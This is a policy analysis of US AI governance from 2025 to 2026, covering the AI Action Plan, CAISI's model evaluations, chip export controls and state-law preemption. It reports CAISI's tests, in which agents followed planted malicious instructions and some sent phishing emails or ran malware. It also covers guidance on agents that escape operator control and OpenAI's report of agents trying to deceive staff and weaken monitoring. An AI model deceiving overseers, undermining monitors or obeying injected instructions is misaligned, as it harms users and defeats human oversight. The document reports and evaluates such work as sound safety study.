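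The judgement that has held up best is from CNAS (2025), which in November called the plan an "ambitious foundation" but also a high-level blueprint that had gaps in coverage and left questions about implementation and authority open. By the Wilson Center's count in August 2026, agencies had completed seven of the 103 recommendations and partly carried out 54, with nine more in progress. They had done best where a department could satisfy a recommendation by issuing a document, and worse where it needed money, construction or the agreement of companies and foreign governments. This pattern fits the safety provisions fairly well, but it does not explain the missing DNA-screening rule, which agencies could largely have written themselves.

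In *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan*, published by the regulatory news service MLex, Whitford and Dress (2026) judged that rapid advances in AI's cyber and autonomous abilities had made the plan's emphasis on national security look prescient, but that the White House had departed from the plan when responding to security vulnerabilities. A likely example came in June 2026, when, according to the Wilson Center, the administration temporarily used export controls to limit foreigners' access to an Anthropic model after the company's partners found ways around its safeguards. The plan had not recommended any measure like this.

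## What changed when the AI Safety Institute was renamed?

On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It stayed inside NIST and still tests American models by agreement with their developers, now with more companies than before. It also gained two jobs related to international competition, assessing foreign models and opposing foreign regulation of American technology. Lutnick formally narrowed its purpose, and most of what it has published since fits that change. The main exception is its October 2026 guidance on AI agents that act outside their operators' control.

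### Lutnick's list of functions

Lutnick announced the change in the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). He complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security", and promised they would no longer limit innovators. This makes little sense as a criticism of the institute, which had no power to regulate or censor anyone.

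The table compares his list of functions with the jobs Biden's officials gave the institute in its founding announcement, its testing agreements and the October 2024 national security memorandum.

| Function | AI Safety Institute | CAISI from June 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing agreements | Voluntary, with OpenAI and Anthropic | Voluntary, with developers and evaluators | Kept |
| Dangers to test for | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, models acting maliciously on their own | "Demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" | Narrower wording |
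| Guidance | Standards for safety, security and testing | Guidelines on security, help with voluntary industry standards | "Safety" dropped |
| Testing environments for researchers | Promised | Absent | Dropped |
| Foreign models | Absent from the founding announcement | Capabilities, adoption, back doors and foreign influence | Added |
| Work abroad | Cooperation with other countries' institutes | Resisting "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation, US dominance of standards | Added |

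A sceptical official could use the word "demonstrable" to rule out work on loss of control, on the grounds that nobody has yet seen a model seriously escape its operators. But Lutnick wrote "such as" before his three examples, so the list is not exhaustive, and a laboratory test can demonstrate a danger before it causes harm outside the laboratory.

Early readers disagreed about the statement. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" in the group's press release, MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. He was pleased that model evaluations and security work would continue, and wanted lawmakers to give the centre enough money and authority. A month later, Paulo Carvao (2025) argued in an opinion article that the new name marked a shift away from long-term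 risk reduction and public accountability, towards "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all". They could both be right, since Carson was discussing the centre's tasks and Carvao its priorities, but both had little of CAISI's work to judge by at the time.

### Staff, directors and money

Neither Lutnick's statement nor NIST's May 2026 announcement of new testing agreements included figures for staff or budget. MacKenzie noted that Trump's budget outline for the coming year would maintain funding for AI research, but that category covers far more than one centre. It is unclear from these documents whether CAISI had more or fewer staff than the institute.

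The leadership is slightly better documented. A week after the renaming, NIST had an acting director, Craig Burkhardt, an acting chief financial officer and an acting chief counsel, according to slides from NIST (2025). By May 2026 Chris Fall was directing CAISI. The centre is still officially part of NIST, as Lutnick had promised. But if its staff now report informally to the White House, as the Associated Press's sources said, it has lost some of the distance from politics that a measurement agency normally gives its scientists.

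### Tests of American models

The testing agreements are the best evidence for Carson's view. In May 2026 the centre added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its original partners, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It had also renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect Lutnick's directions and the AI Action Plan, though NIST did not say which terms changed.

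Developers often give the centre versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what a model can do even when the public version might refuse. Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings, which goes beyond the unclassified evaluations Lutnick assigned to the centre in 2025.

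NIST wrote in the same release that CAISI had completed "more than 40 such evaluations", some of them on models that were still unreleased. The number may include more than tests before release, because the preceding sentence mentions evaluations before release, assessments after release and other research, and "such" could refer to all of these. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports the number simply as evaluations.

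The 40 evaluations might also include some by the old institute. NIST credits CAISI with founding an international network of AI institutes in November 2024, seven months before the name CAISI existed. Because NIST did not list the models, an outsider can confirm only that the centre claims a substantial number of tests, an unknown share of which took place before the models were released.

### Published evaluations of Chinese models

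Under its old name, the institute published pre-deployment evaluations conducted with its British counterpart, as NIST's list of its work shows. Since the renaming, its main published evaluations have measured Chinese models against American ones.

The first, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, came out on 30 September 2025. CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. The best American model solved over 20 per cent more software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

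The security results were worse for DeepSeek. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get round a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. CAISI also tested agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools, by planting malicious instructions where the agents would encounter them. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely than American ones to follow these instructions, and some sent phishing emails or ran malware in the simulation.

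These findings are useful to anyone choosing a model. Lutnick presented them as a victory, announcing that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did. This is reasonable to measure, but it has little to do with whether an AI system might cause a catastrophe.

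CAISI's later work suggests that its measurements were more impartial than Lutnick's comments. In 2025 it found that one American model cost 35 per cent less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, released on 1 May 2026, reported that DeepSeek's new model was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

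For that evaluation, CAISI combined nine benchmarks in cyber, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics into a single score. It borrowed a method from school testing in which each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the results. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves that task half the time. CAISI then converted the abilities to a scale on which every additional 200 points triples the odds of success. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, each give or take about 28 points. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 75 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 per cent.

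CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's published results had put it level with models only two months old. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek's model scored 90 per cent to GPT-5.5's 96 on a public set of science questions, but 44 per cent to GPT-5.5's 78 on PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite software in another programming language. CAISI's estimate deserves more trust than DeepSeek's because developers can't train on questions they have never seen, and CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance.

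But the eight-month figure is rough, because CAISI gave each of the five subjects equal weight and based the cyber score on one benchmark, for which it estimated DeepSeek's result from a sample of the tasks. The published evaluation covers capability and cost but has no results on whether the model's safeguards work. Officials can use it to see who is ahead in AI and by how much, which was one of the jobs Lutnick had added. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, from November 2025, served the same purpose. It found that Moonshot AI's model was the most capable Chinese model at its release.

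Two other assessments covered danger in more detail. According to NIST, CAISI found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, would help develop cyberattacks and refused fewer sensitive biology questions than American models. It seemed harder to jailbreak or hijack than other Chinese models with downloadable weights, but CAISI warned that this protection is limited because people who run such a model on their own computers can bypass its safeguards.

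In July 2026 CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that the model did better than GLM-5.2 but fell far behind the leading American models and failed at the hardest levels. According to NIST, the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks during the tests.

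The American models scored higher on ExploitBench, which means they are better at building attacks, so a reader worried about misuse would want equally detailed reports on their safeguards. CAISI may well have such results from its agreements. Carvao's worry about public accountability looks justified, although politics may not fully explain why the results are unpublished. A company that volunteers an unreleased model can stop doing so if officials publish the model's weaknesses.

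### Standards and work abroad

CAISI has also taken on more work that helps companies sell AI. In February 2026 it launched a programme on standards for AI agents, described in NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. The programme has three parts, which promote industry-led standards, promote open-source protocols, and research agent security and identity. CAISI also planned listening sessions on what keeps businesses from adopting AI.

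The old institute issued two drafts of guidelines to help developers evaluate and reduce the risks of their models, but no final version appears in NIST's list, which runs to spring 2026. The list does include newer documents on the statistics of model evaluations and on monitoring AI systems after release.

The international network survived with ten members, including Britain, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. Its name now includes "Measurement, Evaluation, and Science" in place of "AI Safety Institutes". UK AISI (2026), the British member, described a meeting in Seoul that year where members discussed how to evaluate agents while finishing their first guide to best practice. NIST's list includes no campaign by CAISI against foreign regulation, but this is weak evidence that there was none, because officials would do such work in meetings and negotiations.

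### The second renaming and the ten incident practices

In autumn 2026 the centre changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The change followed an order from Trump telling agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, in most official documents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. NIST's general page on AI, which dates from 2017, is now titled *Super intelligence*. The label covers AI of all kinds, so the new name does not mean the centre now specialises in systems far beyond human ability.

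On 16 October 2026 CAISSI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026). The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. They cover what the agencies call control incidents, in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break its operator's limits or weaken human oversight. Examples include unauthorised payments and unauthorised control of physical machinery. The definition excludes actions that an attacker tricked the agent into taking.

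The agencies recommend giving agents only the access they need, restricting their network connections and blocking ways for them to copy model weights. Developers should assume that agents will often find and exploit security mistakes. Developers should also be able to stop an agent quickly, and should check that monitors and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting it. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that senior leaders should find the risks acceptable before a training run begins or resumes.

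National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* called the document the first government effort to inform designers about the risks of agents. That overlooks CAISI's earlier work on agent security, so the description is too generous, but the subject does depart from the three examples Lutnick gave in 2025. By then, actual incidents could demonstrate loss of control. Two weeks before the practices came out, OpenAI had disclosed another hack of an Australian government website in an incident involving AI agents, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Four days after they came out, OpenAI reported that agents had tried to deceive its staff and weaken its monitoring systems.

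The practices are serious safety work, and they are evidence against the view that the centre now focuses only on competition. Their weakness is that companies are free to ignore them. Existing law requires some reports of cybersecurity incidents, but reports to CAISSI and the NSA about control incidents and near misses are voluntary. The agencies also left a common severity scale for future work, so each company decides which incidents are serious enough to report.

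NIST and the centre are preparing more guidance. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin of 2 November, announced a report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants and listed an update of NIST's general incident response guidelines as future work. On 24 November the centre asked for comments on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the extra ability people gain from using a model, for instance to make a weapon. So even if the centre had stopped publishing research that month, as Head Topics reported, it was still producing guidance on how to test for danger.

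## What happened to the AI diffusion rule and chip export limits?

Biden's Commerce Department issued the AI diffusion rule on 13 January 2025, a week before he left office. The rule capped how much computing power most countries could import as advanced AI chips and controlled exports of the most powerful AI models. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, Trump's officials announced that they would not enforce it, but they did not formally repeal it until November 2026. In the meantime, they agreed to let Nvidia sell China a chip that earlier policy had blocked.

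### Country groups and caps

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports, warned in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that advanced models could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, support powerful cyberattacks and aid mass surveillance. It also wanted to stop China from getting chips through other countries. *The AI Diffusion Framework* (Harithas, 2025), a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, explained that keeping every chip at home was impractical because American companies needed foreign sites for their data centres. The rule therefore covered the whole world, dividing countries into three groups.

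| Group | Members | Advanced chips | Weights of the largest closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allies | 18, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan | No licence for most sales | Presumption of approval |
| Capped countries | All others, including India, Israel, Malaysia and Poland | Presumption of approval up to a national cap | Presumption of denial |
| Embargoed countries | China, Russia, Iran and others under a US arms embargo, plus Macau | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |

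A presumption of denial means that officials refuse a licence unless the applicant gives them a strong reason to grant it.

BIS set the caps in total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H200 can do 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Washington's new AI accelerator export rules*, so its score is:

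989.5 × 16 = 15,832

Each capped country could import 790 million TPP, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. This cap, which was the same for India as for Yemen, had to last through 2027. It was equivalent to about 49,900 H200s or the same number of older H100s. Newer chips would have used it up faster, and Harithas calculated that it would cover only about 13,200 of Nvidia's GB300s.

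Buyers had several ways around the cap:

- An organisation could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. These chips did not count towards the cap.
- A government could double its country's cap by signing an agreement with the United States.
- A company from a capped country could apply to become a "national validated end user". It would then have its own allowance, rising from about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2025 to 320,000 at the end of 2027.
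- A company from the United States or an allied country could become a "universal validated end user" and build data centres almost anywhere under one authorisation. It had to keep at least 75 per cent of its advanced chips in the United States and allied countries, and no more than 7 per cent in any one capped country. American companies also had to keep half of theirs at home.

Validated companies had to meet strict security conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) lists staff vetting, supply-chain security and FedRAMP High, a demanding federal standard for cloud computing. Harithas counted 19 requirements for universal status, including reports on where the company installed its chips and limits on how fast data could leave systems holding model weights. The company also had to check its customers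 and notify the government when someone trained an advanced model. Applicants from capped countries faced extra scrutiny of their efforts to stop relying on Chinese suppliers.

### A buyer in Malaysia

Suppose BIS had enforced the rule, and a Malaysian data-centre company wanted 20,000 H200s in late 2025. The order would use about 317 million TPP, or 40 per cent of Malaysia's cap of 790 million. If BIS had already licensed 600 million TPP for other buyers in Malaysia, the remaining 190 million would cover about 12,000 chips. The company could expect BIS to license those and refuse the other 8,000.

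It could wait for Malaysia to negotiate a higher cap, or apply to become a national validated end user. If approved, it could fit the whole order within its own allowance, and BIS would stop counting its new chips against Malaysia's cap. But four federal departments had to review the application. Data-centre builders usually borrow heavily, and Harithas expected many to lease their buildings to American cloud companies rather than pay interest on empty ones.

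According to Harithas, the aim was to keep capped countries at least a generation behind the frontier, which the rule set at 10^26 training operations. The cap alone would not have done that, because one owner running all 49,900 chips at 40 per cent of their maximum speed could finish a training run of that size in about two months. The rule also depended on the chips being spread among many buyers and on the frontier moving further ahead.

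### Model weights

The rule would have been the first American export control on model weights, as Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025) points out. It would have applied to closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if they were trained with at least 10^26 operations. Biden had used the same threshold for the reporting requirement he placed on developers.

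BIS also claimed authority over some model weights that companies produced abroad using American technology, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI And Controls On Advanced Computing* (2025). Otherwise, a company could have trained a model in Malaysia and sent the weights to China without exporting any from the United States.

The rule exempted weights that a developer published for anyone to download. Harithas thought this would encourage capped countries to turn to open models, where China was the most prolific contributor. A developer could also escape the control by giving its model to everyone, including China.

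### The May 2025 rescission

The diffusion rule was an interim final rule, which takes effect while the agency is still collecting comments. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave companies until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it. On 13 May, BIS announced in a press release that it was rescinding the rule (*Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). Under Secretary Jeffery Kessler told enforcement officials not to enforce it, and BIS promised a regulation to formalise the repeal and another to replace the rule.

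Companies could ignore the rule, but it legally remained in place until BIS issued that regulation. BIS took eighteen months to repeal it, although it could have done so within days because Congress has exempted export controls from the usual duty to take public comments first.

Commerce said the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". The diplomatic complaint is the strongest, because Biden's rule capped chip exports to Poland and the Baltic states, NATO allies that had strongly supported American policy on Ukraine.

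The burden on American companies is harder to judge. The United States already had more than half the world's AI data-centre capacity, and together with its allies it had more than three quarters. Many companies may therefore have met the location limits without moving anything. But Harithas expected Oracle's planned $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia to break the 7 per cent limit.

In May, BIS replaced the rule with three guidance documents, on Chinese AI chips, the use of American chips to train Chinese models, and signs that a buyer might divert chips. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reported that, under the first document, using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world would violate American export controls. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) records that BIS updated Commerce's press release within days. The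 release now refers only to the "risks" of using Chinese chips. Older licensing rules for China and about 40 other countries stayed in force.

The administration also began promoting exports, and in October 2025 it launched the American AI Exports Program to carry out Trump's July order on exporting packages of American AI technology. The administration preferred deals with individual governments, and Steptoe's *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs* warned that a patchwork of such deals could make it easier to divert chips to China.

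### The H20 and the H200

The US government tightened its limits on chip exports to China before loosening them. In April 2025 BIS tightened its controls on AI chips for China, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). Nvidia then needed a licence to sell China the H20, a weaker chip it had designed to stay within the earlier limits. In July officials told the company they would grant licences after all, and in August Trump confirmed that the government would take 15 per cent of the revenue from H20 sales to China.

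In December 2025 Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the more powerful H200, with a 25 per cent fee for the government, as Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports. BIS put the change into a regulation on 15 January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials would now judge each application on its merits if the chip scored below 21,000 TPP and its memory bandwidth was under 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 qualifies, and so does a rival chip from AMD, the MI325X, with a score of 20,800. The exporter has to certify, among other things, that:

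- the sale will not delay orders from American customers;
- its total shipments of that chip to China and Macau will be at most half of its shipments to American users;
- the buyer will screen the people who use the chips remotely;
- an independent American laboratory will test each shipment, if only by sampling.

The volume limit is loose. A company that had shipped a million H200s to American users could sell 500,000 to China. The laboratory can confirm that a chip is no more powerful than the exporter claimed, but officials have to rely on the buyer to tell them who trains what on it.

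Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published the licensing records on 19 November 2026. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China since December, and by 11 May Commerce had approved 879,868 of them, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026). The approved total is more than 17 times the number of H100s India could have imported under its cap through 2027.

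None of the approved chips had shipped by 11 May. Kessler told the committee in July that shipments had begun but were very few, and Nvidia has since said it stopped shipping H200s to China. So the records are good evidence of what Commerce was willing to allow, but the sales had done little by then to increase China's computing power.

The buyers included Tencent, with 150,000 chips, Alibaba, with 75,000, Baidu, with 43,000, and the carmaker BYD, with 4,000. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) notes that all four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. Together they account for 31 per cent of the approvals. Only Tencent, with 17 per cent, was on the list when Commerce approved the sales. The Pentagon added the others in June, according to *House Drops Nvidia AI Chip License Records* (2026), from the conservative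 news site RedState. Commerce said it had followed the January regulation, which in its view added significant national-security requirements.

### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could also rent chips they were not allowed to buy. BIS had banned sales of advanced chips to other countries "for an entity" based in China, but the ban did not clearly cover a Malaysian data centre that kept the chips and sold computing time to Chinese companies. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips as data centres there served Chinese customers.

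On 16 November 2026 BIS released an interim final rule on this practice, due to take effect three days later. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million TPP (about 750 H100s) to companies based in China or another embargoed country. At 40 per cent of their maximum speed, 750 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, so the threshold covers anyone renting out enough computing power for a frontier training run. Data centres that share work count as one. If a data centre's operator will not name its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knows about the prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

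BIS also began requiring licences for all advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. American companies receiving chips there do not need a licence but must report every month. Operators that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to get authorisation. The regulation exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. BIS will consider licence applications case by case, so the regulation's effect will depend heavily on how often officials approve them.

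The legal basis for restricting remote access to chips is uncertain. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not subject to export controls, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau had lobbied for a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority from Congress. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule banned such rentals all along. It also said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the regulation, which WilmerHale saw as a sign of disagreement within the government.

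In the same document, BIS finally repealed the diffusion rule, including its country groups, validated end users and control on model weights. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) treats the new regulation as a successor, but the resemblance is limited because BIS now looks mainly at who uses the computing power and sets no national caps.

### The defence bill

Members of Congress from both parties are trying to put chip limits into the annual defence bill, as Lau, Frame and colleagues reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). They have circulated language from four bills, the AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security, MATCH and BLADE Acts. The latest version of the AI OVERWATCH Act would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries both support adding some chip restrictions,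 but Congress had not settled the final text by the start of December.

A statute would bind the Commerce Department as well as the companies, so an under secretary could not suspend it by instructing his staff. But American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* lists smuggling, uneven enforcement by allies, China's search for alternatives and the cost to American companies as reasons to doubt that export controls will work in the long run. Nvidia has announced that it will require some overseas cloud companies to verify where its chips are.

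### Market share or computing lead

Supporters of selling chips abroad argue that customers who build on American chips will keep buying them, along with American software. In his July 2025 export order, Trump said he wanted other countries to adopt American AI technologies, standards and "governance models" to secure continued American dominance. Countries that cannot buy enough American chips may turn to Chinese suppliers. Harithas worried more that India, the Gulf states and others would build a modest AI industry of their own to reduce their dependence on Washington.

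The case for export limits is that Chinese developers can train competing models on American chips as well as on Chinese ones. Anthropic told the Commerce Department in April 2025 that American dominance in AI depended on keeping its advantage in computing power, and that the diffusion rule would help do so. CNAS (2025) called computing power America's "most defensible advantage" and warned that smuggling was eroding it.

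Both sides include companies with money at stake. Nvidia, which opposed the diffusion rule, sells chips, while Anthropic competes with Chinese developers for customers.

The argument for selling chips is much stronger for India or Malaysia than for China. A Malaysian company that learns to use American chips may well stay with them. China has been trying to replace American technology since the United States imposed sanctions on Huawei in 2019, so its companies have a reason to use Nvidia's chips now and switch later. Chinese companies also had no equally good domestic chip when Biden's rule came out. Harithas put Huawei's 910B at 280 to 400 trillion operations a second, which makes an H200 about two and a half to three and a half times as fast. That gap may have narrowed since, and if Chinese chips catch up, refusing to sell will achieve less.

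Caps on chip exports to friendly countries had a drawback that the rule's supporters tended to understate. The caps were also meant to limit the number of chips that Chinese companies might rent in lightly supervised data centres in those countries. By November 2026 the Trump administration had accepted much of this reasoning for Southeast Asia.

### What chip-tracking plans lost

Some transition plans require governments to know where the most powerful chips are and to limit who can use them. *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Framework*, by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argued that controlling computing power was the most promising way to steer the spread of AI, since every major AI company was short of it. The diffusion rule would have supported such plans. BIS had opened a public dashboard to show how much computing power it had licensed for each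 country. Validated companies would have reported their installations, secured their model weights and told the government about large training runs, including some outside the United States.

The diffusion rule would not have limited the leading American developers, who could train models of any size at home, and it did not provide for a shared limit with China. Slowing the race to superintelligence would have required new rules for the leading countries, although officials could have enforced them with the same records and inspection methods.

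Rescinding the rule removed a way to count exported chips as well as the caps on them. For eighteen months, suppliers could ship advanced chips to countries such as India, Malaysia and Brazil without the licences that would have recorded them. To find those chips now, a government will have to trace them through sales records and customs data, and some will have changed hands. The November rule should produce better information about five countries and about data centres with Chinese customers. Malaysia has started to fill part of the gap itself. Its trade minister said in November that data centres there will have to disclose their imports of AI chips and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

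## How far has Washington got in overriding state AI laws?

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI laws, and no court appears to have struck one down at the administration's request. Trump and his allies had been trying to do so for about a year and a half, through a budget bill, a defence bill, an executive order, lawsuits and a proposed agency statement. They may still have discouraged some states. Utah's Senate let a frontier safety bill die after the White House objected, and Colorado replaced its AI Act while the Justice Department was suing over it.

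The main state laws at stake for frontier developers are those of California, New York and Illinois, which impose safety duties not found in any federal statute. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill now before the House, would replace those duties with federal ones. Its Democratic author is rewriting it so that stricter state laws would stay in force.

### Who can displace a state law

Federal law overriding state law is called preemption. The power comes from the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019) describes two kinds. A federal law can state that it overrides state law on some subject (express preemption), or a court can find that it does so by implication, for example because a company could not obey both laws.

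Congress can preempt state law by statute, and a federal agency can do so by regulation if Congress has authorised it. An executive order alone cannot preempt state law, because it binds only federal agencies. Without a statute authorising preemption, the president can only tell federal officials to use their existing powers, such as suing a state or, where Congress allows it, setting conditions on grants.

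Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, wrote in December 2025 that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The administration has partly conceded this by repeatedly asking Congress for a statute.

### The ten-year moratorium

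In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget reconciliation bill, a type of bill that the Senate can pass by simple majority. Senate rules bar provisions that don't really concern the budget from such bills, so Senate Republicans, led by Ted Cruz, turned the moratorium into a condition on federal money. Any state that wanted a share of $500 million in new broadband funding would have to stop enforcing its AI laws.

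On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. The opponents included social conservatives and parents' groups as well as Democrats. The Senate might still accept preemption that came with federal safety rules, which the moratorium lacked.

That November, Trump asked House Republicans to put a ban on state AI regulation into the annual defence bill or pass it separately. Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025) quotes the consumer group Public Citizen, which replied that Congress should instead write national protections "as a regulatory floor". The defence bill passed without the ban. By March 2026, Republican leaders were considering a third option, adding it to a package of children's online safety bills, according to PYMNTS's *White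 House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*.

### Order 14365 and the letter to Utah

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set up an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department solely to contest state AI laws. He also told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state AI laws. States with such laws would lose access to "non-deployment" funds from BEAD, a federal programme that pays for broadband networks. These funds are the money left after a state has paid for building the networks.

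The task force can challenge a state AI law in court, but it must persuade a judge that the law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute. Congress has passed no statute on frontier models, so there is little federal law for a state safety law to conflict with. The broadband condition is a more practical threat because officials can withhold money without winning a case first. But Congress created BEAD, and a state that lost funds could argue that Congress never allowed this condition.

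The White House also put pressure on states informally. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, had proposed HB 286, a bill covering developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. The largest of them would have had to publish safety plans and report incidents to the state within 15 days. In February 2026 a White House office wrote to the Republican leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which it considered "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Although the letter had no legal force, it may have done more to stop a frontier safety law than anything the task force has filed. Fiefia then beat a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5 per cent of the vote, and he plans to reintroduce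 the bill.

### The March 2026 framework

On 20 March 2026 the White House published a framework for the national AI law it wanted Congress to pass. Lennett (2026), in *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*, reports that the framework called on Congress to override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" or that work against the national strategy for AI dominance. States would keep general laws protecting children and consumers, control over where data centres go, and rules for their own use of AI.

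The White House opposed creating a new federal body to regulate AI and preferred existing regulators and industry-led standards. It also wanted to override state laws on developers' liability, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026). If Congress had followed this advice, frontier developers would have been released from state duties without coming under a federal safety regulator.

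Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, proposed a broader bill, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which combined preemption with protections for children, intellectual property and conservative speech. Lennett saw this as an attempt to win over Republicans who had previously resisted preemption.

### Colorado and the Federal Trade Commission

Colorado's 2024 AI Act mainly addressed discrimination by AI systems used in decisions such as hiring and lending, rather than frontier safety. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mostly on giving people notice. According to Broadband Breakfast, EPIC complained that the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

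The administration got much of what it wanted, but no precedent to use against other states. It's also unclear how much the lawsuits contributed to the change, because Polis had been doubtful about the act since he signed it, and the legislature had already postponed it once.

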